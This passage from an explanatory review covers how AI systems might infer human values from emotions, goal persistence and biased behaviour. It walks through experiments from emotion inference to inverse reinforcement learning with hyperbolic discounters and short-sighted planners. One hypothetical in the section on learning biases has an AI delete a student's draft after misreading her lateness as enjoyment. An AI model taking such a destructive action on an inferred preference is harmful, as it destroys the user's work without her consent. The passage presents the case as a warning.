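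In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) asked participants to infer a character's goal. In their story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw a photograph of Grace's face as she found out, and judged whether she had wanted him to live or die and whether she had believed he was on the plane. They could infer what she wanted, but not what she had believed in six of the eight versions. Other participants, who also saw her expression before she learned John's fate, identified both in every version. Across the experiments, a Bayesian model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.95 or higher.

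That is a remarkable fit, but Grace is fictional. The researchers chose expressions to suit each combination of belief and desire, so an answer counted as correct if it matched their assumptions about faces.

Real goals are also more mixed than wanting someone to live or die. Houlihan and colleagues used the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. Observers saw a player's photograph, the size of the pot and both choices, and predicted how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions. The last column of the table compares players whose opponents made the same choice.

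| Player | Opponent | Player receives | Emotions observers expected more of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | Half | Relief, gratitude |
| Steals | Splits | Everything | Guilt |
| Splits | Steals | Nothing | Envy, contempt |
| Steals | Steals | Nothing | Guilt, regret |

For a pot of a given size, observers expected about as much joy from a player who split and took half as from one who stole and took everything, so money alone can't explain the joy they expected.

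The researchers' model infers from the player's choice what she probably wanted and expected. She may want money, dislike ending up behind the other player, dislike ending up ahead, and care how the audience will judge her on each of these. The model then calculates how well the result satisfied those motives, how it compared with what she expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts these appraisals into emotions using a rule the researchers fitted to the predictions of 554 observers.

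They tested it on 1,512 other observers, who also saw a short description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google". On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.85. A version that learned nothing about the player's motives from her choice scored 0.76, and one in which players cared only about money scored 0.66.

The task closest to what a personal assistant must do was predicting how observers' expectations for a particular player would differ from their expectations for players in general. The full model scored 0.44 on this task, and the two reduced versions scored 0.09 and 0.12. Inferring motives therefore mattered most for telling individuals apart. Even the full model told them apart only moderately well, partly because observers disagreed with each other about how the players differed.

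Houlihan and colleagues modelled people's intuitive theory of emotion, which is accurate in some settings and systematically wrong in others. They say explicitly that they did not test whether observers were right about the players' feelings. An AI that took its 0.7 and 0.2 from such data would inherit the observers' mistakes. The data would be a reasonable starting point, but someone would still need to check the results against what real people wanted.

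### Hidden, ambiguous and mistaken feelings

People often hide what they feel, but an AI that allows for this can still learn from their expressions. Suppose the sister hides her disappointment half the time and never fakes it. Visible disappointment still raises the probability that she wanted more money to 78%, because hiding halves the chance of seeing disappointment whether or not she wanted more. A calm face becomes weaker evidence, and lowers the probability to 42% instead of 27%.

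Faking weakens the evidence more. If she pretends to be disappointed half the time when she isn't, perhaps to be kind to her brother, visible disappointment raises the probability only to 59%. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* notes that people concede more in negotiations to someone who seems angry, so she may also have a reason to exaggerate her anger. An AI can correct for this only if it knows roughly how often she pretends, which probably depends on whom she is talking to.

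Another objection is that one expression can have many causes. In their 2018 review, Ong and colleagues note that intense good and bad events can produce similar facial expressions, and that people from different cultures read them differently. They also distinguish anger at a bad result from anger at the unfair process that led to it. If the sister is angry because her brother found a buyer without asking her, an offer of £500 won't help.

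The usual reply is to interpret the expression together with its context. Ong and colleagues tested this in 2015 by showing 465 people the result of a wheel spin, the player's face, or both. When people saw both, a model that weighted each cue by its reliability predicted their judgements of the player's emotions with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for a model using only the face and 0.69 for one using only the result. In a similar experiment with words, people who read only that a player had said "dang" rated his happiness at 2.7 out of 9. For one large win, they expected the winner's happiness to be 8.2 without a comment and 8.8 when he said "dang".

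This reply works best when the AI knows what happened. *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions* observes that most studies of what people infer from emotions supply a clear cause, so they reveal little about inference when the cause is unknown. An assistant faces this harder case when it hears only an angry voice.

Emotions can also rest on false beliefs. The sister may be furious because she thinks the buyer offered £2,000 and her brother is hiding half of it. Her belief is wrong, but her anger is still evidence that she cares about being treated fairly. The AI should therefore infer her beliefs and desires together, as Wu and colleagues' participants did. It could also show her the buyer's letter and see whether her anger fades. But when Grace had caused the outcome herself, through an action that was unlikely given what she believed and wanted, participants failed to recover her beliefs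 even after seeing both of her expressions.

An AI can correctly infer the motive behind an emotion and still be unsure what to do. In Houlihan and colleagues' model, envy comes partly from a dislike of being worse off than the other player. An AI might correctly infer that a woman who envies her sister's house has this motive, but she may wish she didn't have it. Whether to count the motive among her values is a normative assumption that the AI can't infer from her envy.

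### Emotions as priorities among goals

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, propose a role for emotion between changing a person's rewards and revealing them. In their model, an emotional preference is a shift in the priority of goals that an agent already has. Suppose accepting £300 scores 3 for money and −4 for fairness, while refusing scores 0 for both. If the sister gives money a weight of 0.7 and fairness 0.3 when calm, accepting is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9, so she accepts. If anger swaps the weights, accepting is worth −1.9, so she refuses, although she still cares about both money and fairness.

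Liu and colleagues built an artificial agent with two parts. One had already learned to act under many weightings of achievement, energy and safety. The other learned which weighting to use in each situation, and its only reward came from a higher goal such as long-term survival. In simulated grid worlds they designed, the agent learned to switch priorities as its circumstances changed, and it did better than the agents they tested with fixed or hand-written priorities.

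The experiments show that an agent can learn useful shifts in priority without anyone programming them. They do not test whether human emotions work this way, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to have a complete model of human emotion. The idea is also hard to apply to people, because the designers could check whether a change of priorities served the agent's higher goal only because they had chosen that goal. Nobody has given the AI a higher goal for the sister, so it can't check whether her anger gave fairness the right weight or too much.

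Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, turned a related psychological theory into equations. Appraisal theories explain feelings by how a person evaluates an event. In this theory, feelings also depend on how promising her available actions are. For an agent that has not yet reached its goal, the simplest version is

affect = −(value of the goal × distance from it) + (value of the goal × chance that the best action will achieve it)

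In one simulation, the agent wants to roll a six. The goal has a value of 1 and the agent starts at a distance of 5, so its affect is −5. When it learns that it can roll a die, its affect rises slightly to −5 + 1/6 ≈ −4.8. Rolling a six raises its affect to +1. In another simulation, the agent walks down a corridor with a 10% chance of falling into a trap at each step. If it knows the odds, its expectation of success rises from 59% with five steps left to 90% with one step left, so its affect climbs as it nears success and drops sharply if it fails.

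Hilpert and colleagues gave their agents only one goal at a time, so they did not test how emotions set priorities among several goals. They also left the comparison with human feelings to future work. The theory allows a person to close the gap between her situation and her goal by acting, reinterpreting the situation, or changing or devaluing the goal, but the simulated agents could only act. If the sister stops being upset about the piano, she may have come to see her brother's offer differently, or she may care less about an equal share.

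## When do people keep a goal and when do they give it up?

If the sister stops wanting an equal share of the piano money, she will value an offer of £500 only for the money, not for its fairness. Her goal helped determine how rewarding the offer was, so the reward changes when she revises the goal. This complicates inverse reinforcement learning, which usually looks for one fixed reward function behind everything a person does. An AI that watched her before and after the change would fit a single function to two sets of goals.

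### Goals that define rewards

A program that learns to play a video game receives its rewards as points. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield observe that nothing in nature hands out points. An animal tastes an apple and has to work out for itself how good that is. They suggest that people have *setpoints*, which are desired levels of things like savings, health or professional status, much as the body has a desired temperature. Reward is then progress towards the setpoints:

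reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose a woman is 4 units short of her savings goal and 3 units short of her fitness goal. One way to combine the gaps is to calculate a total distance, √(4² + 3²) = 5, and reward her for reducing it. If she closes the savings gap by 1 unit, the distance falls to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. Closing the fitness gap by 1 unit instead gives a reward of 0.53. If she gives up the fitness goal, only the savings gap counts, and the same fitness progress gives no reward.

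Juechems and Summerfield think this explains how a student can choose a career without comparing every possible future. She decides to become a lawyer, then judges exams and evenings out by whether they bring her closer to becoming one. They accept that some behaviour has no such goal, as when people take another bite of dessert even though they are full.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that goals also affect what people notice and which actions they consider. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for a friend and the other racing, who notice different things, consider different moves and find different results rewarding. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* reports four studies in which people picked either the best or the worst item from a set. Their decision speed depended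 on how well the items fitted the instruction, not on how rewarding the items were.

Molinaro and Collins acknowledge a circularity here. Goals determine what is rewarding, but people choose goals partly for the rewards they expect. The researchers suggest that this circularity may be a real feature of human motivation. Success at a goal makes it more attractive, which could help explain both how people develop lasting interests and how a drug comes to dominate someone's life.

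In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) represented goals as short computer programs that score a person's behaviour. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom, and translated the 98 games into programs by hand. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A program can score that whole sequence of events, not just each moment.

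The five most common structures in these programs made up almost half of all uses, but half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. An AI could therefore expect a new goal to contain both familiar parts and some it had never seen. Davidson and colleagues also built a model that invented games. Human raters scored its games about the same as people's games when the two were of similar kinds, but found its more unusual games less human-like. But the players had described their games in words, so the study doesn't show that an AI could recover such programs from behaviour.

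An AI may correctly infer a person's goal and still learn little about their values. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), Holton, Niv and O'Reilly borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once a game begins they mostly want to win. An AI that saw only the match might conclude that a footballer greatly values getting a ball into a net. Concrete goals like scoring can guide her from moment to moment in a way that "health" and "friendship" can't. But she may keep pursuing the goal after it stops serving the values that led her to adopt it, for example by playing on with an injury.

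### Filling a fishing net

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this kind of persistence with a game. Players filled a net with crab, octopus or fish and earned 25p for each full net. In every round they saw how much of each creature they could add. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched from crab to octopus lost all her crab. The amounts on offer drifted from round to round and sometimes jumped up or down.

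Suppose a player has 24 crab in a net with room for 40. The crab on offer falls to 2 per round, while the octopus rises to 12. If these amounts last, she should give up the crab, because she needs eight more rounds to finish with crab but only four to fill an empty net with octopus.

The researchers estimated the best choice in each round by simulating how the offers might change. The 30 players' choices matched this calculation more closely than any of the simpler rules the researchers tested, but the players kept their current creature too long. They were more reluctant to switch when the net was fuller. This bias was fairly consistent between two sessions (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), although both were on the same day.

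Players switched goals either because the current goal got worse, which the researchers call *frustration*, or because an alternative got better, which they call *temptation*. Both had less influence as the net filled, but the effect of temptation declined more. Holton and colleagues thought that players were paying less attention to the alternatives, so they added a memory test. Pictures of the three creatures appeared for half a second, and players clicked where each had been. They were faster and more accurate for the creature they were collecting, even though they knew the test had no effect on later offers. Players with a larger accuracy advantage for that creature also tended to persist too long with their goal (a correlation of 0.50).

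Brain scans showed that activity in the vmPFC tracked the player's progress even between choices. Players with a stronger progress signal had a stronger bias towards persisting and a larger advantage in the memory test.

To test whether the vmPFC contributes to persistence, the researchers recruited 26 patients with brain damage, and 23 completed the game. Only damage to the vmPFC predicted less excessive persistence. The five patients with damage there filled their nets faster than the other patients and no slower than healthy people of the same age. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's.

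The scans and the patient results implicate the same area, which is good evidence that it supports commitment, although there were only five patients. The evidence that it does so through attention is weaker, because it rests mainly on correlations among the 30 healthy players. Less commitment was an advantage in this game, but Holton and colleagues expect that concentrating on one goal is often useful in ordinary life.

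### Sunk costs and the effect of choosing

Sticking with a half-full net resembles the *sunk-cost fallacy*, in which people let time, effort or money they can't recover influence a decision about the future. For example, someone might sit through a dull play because the ticket was expensive. But the crab already in the net brings the next 25p closer, while the price of the ticket doesn't make the play any better. Before an AI treats persistence as a bias, it has to allow for the real advantage of being nearly finished, as Holton and colleagues did.

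One explanation of sunk-cost effects comes from prospect theory, a theory of choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains. Suppose losses count double, and spending £50 on a project gives a 60% chance of getting £100 back. A woman who has spent nothing so far values this at 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so she declines. Another woman has the same prospects from this point on, but she has already lost £100 on the project and still measures her losses from where she began. She values stopping at −200. Continuing would leave her down £50 or £150, which she values at 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × (−300) = −180, so she continues.

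People become committed to a goal before they have invested anything in it, so sunk costs can't be the whole explanation. Holton and colleagues' 2025 review describes a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and saw the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their choice after seeing the costs, even though they had not yet done any work towards it.

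Choosing may also change how much people like what they chose (*choice-induced preference change*). In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this pattern can appear without any change in liking. Suppose a woman gives a toaster and a lamp the same rating, then picks the toaster. She probably liked the toaster slightly more all along, so she is likely to rate it higher the next time. Chen and Risen found a similar pattern even when people gave both sets of ratings before they chose.

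In the same year, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem by leading people to believe they had chosen a holiday destination that was really picked at random. People still rated the destination more highly afterwards, so the effect is probably real, but smaller than Brehm's method suggests. An AI watching someone choose may therefore be seeing her form a preference as well as express one.

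### The pull of progress

Players of the fishing game lost their progress when they switched. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed that penalty in *Building momentum*. Their players collected cat, hat and car tokens, and earned 10 points for completing a set, or suit. In each round they turned over a card for one suit, which might give them a token. They could switch suits at any time and keep all their tokens. One suit had better odds than the others. The game changed which suit this was every 30 rounds and announced each change.

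| Experiment | Players | Tokens needed | Chance of a token for the best suit and the others | What players knew about the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 7 | 80% and 20%, 70% and 30%, or 60% and 40% | One suit was best |
| 2 | 49 | 7 | 75% and 25%, or 55% and 45% | One suit was best |
| 3 | 67 | 7 | As in experiment 1 | The two percentages, but not which suit was best |
| 4 | 39 | 4, 6 or 8 | Adjusted to the length of each suit | One suit was best |

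Suppose a player has 5 of the 7 cat tokens when the chance of getting another falls to 20%. She needs two more, which will take 2 / 0.2 = 10 rounds on average. She has no hat tokens, but the chance of getting one is now 80%, so a complete hat suit will take an average of 7 / 0.8 = 8.75 rounds, and switching is faster. If she had 6 cat tokens, she would need only 1 / 0.2 = 5 more rounds on average and should stay with cats.

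This assumes that she wants to complete a suit as soon as possible. If she only wants the most suits by the end of the game, she should usually collect hats in both cases, because she keeps her cat tokens and hats arrive four times as fast. So whether staying with 6 cat tokens is a mistake depends on which of these she wants.

Aenugu and O'Doherty compared people with a simulated player that looks ahead. It values a suit by

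Q(s) = p × γ × Q(s + 1) + (1 − p) × γ × Q(s)

where s is the number of tokens collected, p is the estimated chance of getting another, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. With γ at 0.95 and no limit on how far ahead the player looks, each missing token multiplies the value of a suit by 0.792 when the chance is 20%, and by 0.938 when it is 80%. If a complete suit is worth 1, the cat suit with two tokens missing is worth 0.792² = 0.63 and the empty hat suit is worth 0.938⁷ = 0.64. With only one cat token missing, the cat suit is worth 0.79. The formula therefore gives the same advice as counting rounds.

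Real players favoured the suit they had nearly completed more strongly than the forward-looking player would. In the first two experiments, when the most complete suit differed from the forward-looking player's choice, people chose the most complete suit more often. They also tended to return to it after switching away, so reluctance to change doesn't fully explain the bias. Telling players the odds in experiment 3 reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

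### The momentum model

To explain the bias, Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its *momentum*, which is the progress they have made multiplied by their current speed. (Eldar and colleagues used the same word for the direction in which rewards are changing.) In their model,

Q = v × m + b

Here m is the fraction of the suit that the player has completed, v is her learned estimate of speed, and b lets a suit have some value even when it is empty. After each round, she compares the suit's new value with its old one and adjusts both estimates:

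δ = γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

new v = v + α × δ × m

new b = b + α × δ

where δ is the prediction error and α is the learning rate.

Suppose a player has 5 of 7 cat tokens, with v at 0.8 and b at 0.1. The cat suit has a value of 0.8 × 5/7 + 0.1 = 0.67, and an empty hat suit with the same b has a value of 0.1. With γ at 0.95 and α at 0.4, a round without a cat token gives a prediction error of −0.034, and the cat suit's value falls only to 0.65. After ten such rounds in a row, its value is still 0.49, so the player keeps preferring cats long after the odds have turned against that suit.

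In all four experiments, the momentum model fitted players' choices better than the alternatives, which included a model that looks ahead but learns the odds poorly. All the models allowed for a tendency to repeat recent choices, so that habit alone would not explain the result. Experiment 4 tested the models' predictions for suits of different lengths. For example, a player with 2 of 4 cat tokens and 6 of 8 car tokens needs two more for either suit, but in the momentum model the car suit is 75% complete and the cat suit only 50%. When fitted to people's choices, the forward-looking model favoured the shorter suit more than people did, while the momentum model did not.

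The momentum model fits most players, but not all. Aenugu and O'Doherty compared it with a rival strategy of finding the suit with the best odds and staying with it. The momentum model was the better account for 72% of players in experiment 1. In experiment 3, where players knew the odds, this fell to 58%, and the players who fitted the rival strategy did better at the game. An AI that applied the momentum model to everyone would attribute a bias to some people who don't have one.

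Momentum is also a reasonable shortcut in some conditions. In simulations where the odds changed gradually, it earned almost as much as looking ahead and needed less computation. It did worse when the odds changed suddenly, as they did in the experiments.

### Quitting an uncertain wait

People can also seem to give up too early. Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argued in 2013 that someone who stops waiting for a reward may have learned something from the wait.

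Suppose a woman calls a helpline that answers 80% of calls after two minutes and the rest after forty. When she dials, she expects to wait 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 minutes. If nobody has answered after three minutes, she can expect to wait another 37. If she can call again with the same odds, she should hang up as soon as two minutes pass without an answer. If she does this each time, she will wait 2.5 minutes in total on average. Her patience hasn't changed, though to an observer her hanging up might look like the change of mind that hyperbolic discounting produces.

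If the wait were equally likely to be any length up to twenty minutes, she would instead have more reason to continue the longer she had waited. At the start she would expect to wait ten minutes, but after ten minutes on the line she would expect to wait only five more.

*The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* (2017) describes a game for studying such decisions. A token worth nothing appears on a screen and becomes worth 10 cents after an unpredictable delay. Players have seven minutes to earn as much as they can, and may discard a token at any point to get a new one. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* (2017), people adjusted to the kind of wait they faced. They were about three times as likely to quit at any given moment when a few delays were very long as when delays were spread evenly.

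Quitting can still be a mistake, and so can waiting too long. *When to quit* (September 2026) reports a version of the game in which players should have given up after three seconds. Two groups of people with depression waited significantly longer than healthy people. But in an earlier version that rewarded long waits, people with depression had been less willing to wait than others. A general preference for waiting or quitting can't explain both results. To judge whether someone gave up too soon, an AI needs to know what delays that person had learned to expect.

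### When stubbornness helps

People who persist too long in a short game may be following a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly give the example of deciding in the morning to cook lasagne. The decision lets a person ignore every other recipe in the shop and ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. If the shop has no lasagne sheets, she may drive to another one rather than reconsider dinner. People often change how they pursue a goal while stubbornly keeping the goal itself.

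Refusing to reconsider can also protect a decision from temptation. If the smoker decides at breakfast to quit, she may do better not to reconsider at noon, when her colleague offers her a cigarette. Philosophers call this *rational non-reconsideration*. A helpful AI that asked her at noon whether she still wanted to quit might undo the protection. The evidence that goals suppress temptation in this way is still limited. In one study the review cites, reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a tempting word such as "basketball".

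### Revised, lapsed or postponed?

Suppose a smoker resolved in January to quit, and by March she is smoking every day. She may have revised her goal and no longer want to quit. She may have lapsed, still wanting to quit but repeatedly giving in. Or she may have postponed quitting until after she moves house. Her smoking is the same in all three cases, so an observer would need other evidence to tell which one is true.

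| Evidence | Revised | Lapsed | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before she started smoking again | She learned something new, or came to care more about something else | Someone offered her a cigarette, or she had a quarrel | She had to prepare for the move |
| What she does when the temptation or the move is over | Keeps smoking | Tries to quit again | Tries to quit again, perhaps on a date she had set |
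| How she feels about a day without cigarettes | Indifferent or annoyed | Pleased | Pleased, but not worried if the next day is different |
| What she does with her nicotine patches | Gives them away | Keeps them or buys more | Puts them away for later |

Her feelings are evidence of whether she still has the goal, because a goal helps define what is rewarding. If she has kept it, progress towards it should please her even while she is failing. Her attention might also be evidence, since players in the fishing game quickly shifted their attention to a new creature when they switched to it. Trying a new method, such as replacing patches with a support group, suggests that she has kept the goal and changed only the means.

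None of these signs is reliable alone. Addiction can keep her smoking long after the colleague has left, and a lapse can feel like a relief. Asking her would help, but people's answers don't always match what they do next, even in a simple game. Aenugu and O'Doherty asked players every third round which suit they were pursuing, and the next card they chose matched their answer only 73% to 80% of the time. Some players may have been exploring other suits without giving up their goal, and others may have answered carelessly.

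A long silence doesn't prove that someone has abandoned a goal, either. Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, propose that a circuit linking the vmPFC and the ventral striatum selects goals and keeps them active. They quote a report on a patient whose doctors had just started stimulating her ventral striatum with an electrode. Within a minute she said she wanted to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime from twelve years earlier. We can't tell from one remark whether the stimulation revived an old goal or gave her a new one, but it would have been too hasty for an AI to delete bowling from her interests after a year.

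Lapses can also lead people to revise a goal. If choosing something makes people like it more, each cigarette the smoker accepts in March may slightly weaken her wish to quit. By June she might sincerely say that she no longer wants to quit. An AI that first met her then would need to know about March to see that her change of goal began with lapses.

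## Do AI systems infer preferences better when they model human failings?

An AI that allows for the smoker's lapses might more accurately predict when she will light a cigarette and infer what she wants. Researchers can check its predictions against what she does, but they have no record of her true values to check its inferences against. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people for their reward functions wouldn't solve this. The experimenters would have to guess which biases had affected the answers, and they might never find out if they guessed wrong. Researchers who want to test how well an algorithm recovers values therefore mostly use simulated people whose reward functions they have written themselves.

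### Donuts and a vegetarian café

In Evans and colleagues' experiments, simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. They discount hyperbolically and may be wrong about which restaurants are open. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut brings 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while a meal at the vegetarian café brings 2 and then 10. With a discount rate k of 1 per step, a woman who is three steps from the donut shop and five from the café values the donut at 0.9 and the café at 1.8, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop, she values the donut at 6 and the café, now two steps away, at 3.2.

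Her route depends on whether she anticipates this. A *naive* planner assumes she will stick to her plan, so she takes the short route past the donut shop and ends up inside. A *sophisticated* planner knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability, given the route, of many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rates, levels of random error and types of planner. If a woman walks towards the café and turns into the donut shop on the way, she is probably either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, her lapse puts a lower and an upper limit on how much she values the café. It must be worth more to her than the donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have resisted the donut.

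In the hardest test, someone ate at the donut shop on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café trip only as random error. Fifty human judges saw the same three trips, and 54% chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this isn't clearly a majority, but if the judges had simply counted trips, all of them would have chosen donuts.

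In another experiment, 120 judges knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the route. Other judges, who had none of this background, more often suggested a simple preference or a mistaken belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open. The algorithm's three most likely explanations were the same as this second group's.

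These experiments test whether the algorithm interprets behaviour as other people would, not whether it predicts real behaviour or recovers anyone's real values. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### A donut, a smoothie and two systems

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models temptation as a conflict between two systems. System 1 is fast and wants immediate gratification. System 2 deliberates, and pays a *control cost* whenever it overrules system 1. The person chooses the action with the highest

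combined value = r₂(a) − ψ × ( r₁(a*) − r₁(a) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, a* is the action system 1 wants most, and ψ sets how costly control is.

In his example, a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. The donut's combined value is −1 and the smoothie's is 1 − ψ, so a dieter takes the smoothie only if ψ is below 2. If she is ordering for tomorrow, the day's delay multiplies rewards by 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2. Control then takes less effort, and she orders the smoothie if ψ is below 3.3. With ψ at 3, she eats a donut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

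Peysakhovich simulated such people on a grid with one donut and one smoothie. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which models people as single rational planners, inferred that they liked donuts, because those who started near the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this result would offer them a donut when they would be better off with nothing. An algorithm with the correct two-system planner inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

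Errors in the details of the planner could still matter. In one version of the model, system 1 foresees that system 2 will overrule it later, and in the other it doesn't. An algorithm that wrongly assumed no foresight got the preferences wrong, while one that wrongly assumed foresight still ranked them correctly.

This does test whether an algorithm can recover values, but the test was easy because Peysakhovich gave the algorithm the true discount rates and defined system 2's rewards as the person's real goals. If system 1's impulses are sometimes right, as the rats' Pavlovian reaction to the salt lever was, an AI using that definition would discard something valuable.

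### Learning the failings from data

An AI that assumes the wrong failing can also make serious mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An AI that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might decide that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

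Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward function into a policy, using the behaviour of twelve kinds of simulated people. These were perfect planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted people, and people who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, each with and without Boltzmann errors.

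Some starting assumption is unavoidable, because a sufficiently flexible planner can explain any behaviour with any reward function. One version of the algorithm was first trained on tasks with known rewards. Another started with a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. A third version, run for comparison, used neither approach.

To test how well the algorithm recovered values, they acted on the rewards it inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. To test prediction, they had the algorithm guess each simulated person's moves on new maps with the same rewards but walls in different places. The table shows averages over the twelve kinds of simulated people.

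| How the algorithm got its planner | Share of possible reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% | 59% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 59% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Started from perfect planning, then learned | 86% | 61% |
| Learned it with no starting assumption | 3% | 69% |

The algorithm with no starting assumption was the best at predicting what people would do, but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. When the researchers replaced the neural network with an exact planner, the algorithm learned enough about the preferences of people who planned perfectly to earn 98% of the possible reward for them, but predicted only 26% of their moves. Guessing among the five possible moves would have been right 20% of the time. Several moves were often equally good, which lowered all the prediction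 scores.

Comparison with the exact planner also showed that the neural network's approximations lost about as much as learning the biases could gain. For the same perfect planners, the two versions that learned with some help earned only 86% to 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for now, AI would need a middle ground between pure learning and assumptions about known biases.

Their measure of recovery is also lenient. They suspect an algorithm could often score well just by finding the best square on the map, even if it was wrong about the others. A person's values don't usually have a single best state that she can stay in for good.

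### Why a lapse can reveal more than a good choice

Chan and colleagues compared failings more systematically by writing them all as changes to one equation. The *Bellman update* is a standard way to compute a perfect planner's values:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) ]

The value of a situation s is the average return from the best available action a. For each possible next situation s′, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of s′, then multiplies the sum by the probability P of reaching s′. The planner repeats this update until its estimates stop changing.

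| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting failing |
|---|---|---|
| max | Better actions are only more likely | Random error |
| P | Good outcomes seem more probable than they are | Optimism |
| r | Losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| The sum of present and future reward | Only the most intense moment counts | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| γ | Future rewards count for less | Short-sightedness |

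They simulated people with these and other failings in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores were better. An algorithm that gave all 64 functions equal probability would score 4.16. One that became confident in the wrong function and gave the true one a probability of 0.1% would score 6.9.

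When the simulated people had systematic failings but the algorithm assumed they made only Boltzmann errors, its inferences could be worse than making no inference at all.

More surprisingly, algorithms that correctly modeled a planner's failing could infer more about the reward function from her behavior than from a perfect planner's. This was true at some strength of every failing except loss aversion. For example, suppose there is a reward of 4 on the far side of a hole and a nearby reward worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner heads for the 4 in either case, so her route reveals nothing about the nearby reward. A short-sighted planner goes to the nearby reward only if it is worth 1, so her route reveals its value.

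Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Treating all four as equally likely scores 1.39, and lower scores are better. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward function, and the algorithm scored 1.38. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the score fell to 0.69.

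Chan and colleagues' results don't show that human failings usually make values easier to infer. They compared perfect planning with each failing at its most revealing strength, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, revealed less. The algorithm was also given the exact failing, which it never would be with a real person. Still, an algorithm given the type of failing but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors, so even just being told that someone is short-sighted could help an AI.

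### Adjusting the amount of error

A simpler approach is to keep the Boltzmann formula and choose β more carefully. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues gave people a known reward function to pursue, fitted β to their behavior, and then used the fitted value to infer other reward functions.

They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a woman mistakenly takes an option worth 1 unit less to her than the alternative. With β at 1, the formula gives this a 27% chance, so the mistake is weak evidence against her true reward function. With β at 10, the chance is about 0.005%, so one mistake nearly rules out the true function.

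In simulations, fitting β improved the recovery of rewards from short-sighted people but not from optimistic ones. When the short-sightedness was extreme, the Boltzmann formula could match people's behaviour almost perfectly, but an algorithm using it still recovered their rewards less well than one with the correct planner. Many reward functions explained the behaviour equally well, so the close match didn't help the algorithm choose between them.

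Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people. Fitting β helped when people steered through a slippery grid, but made little difference when they only compared two routes, a task they did almost perfectly. This is a rare test of recovering rewards from real behaviour. It was possible because the researchers told people which rewards to pursue, so it doesn't show that the method would work for people's own goals.

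### Pedestrians and drivers

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic planner and tested it on people playing two games for a score. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road with traffic. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and overtook other cars.

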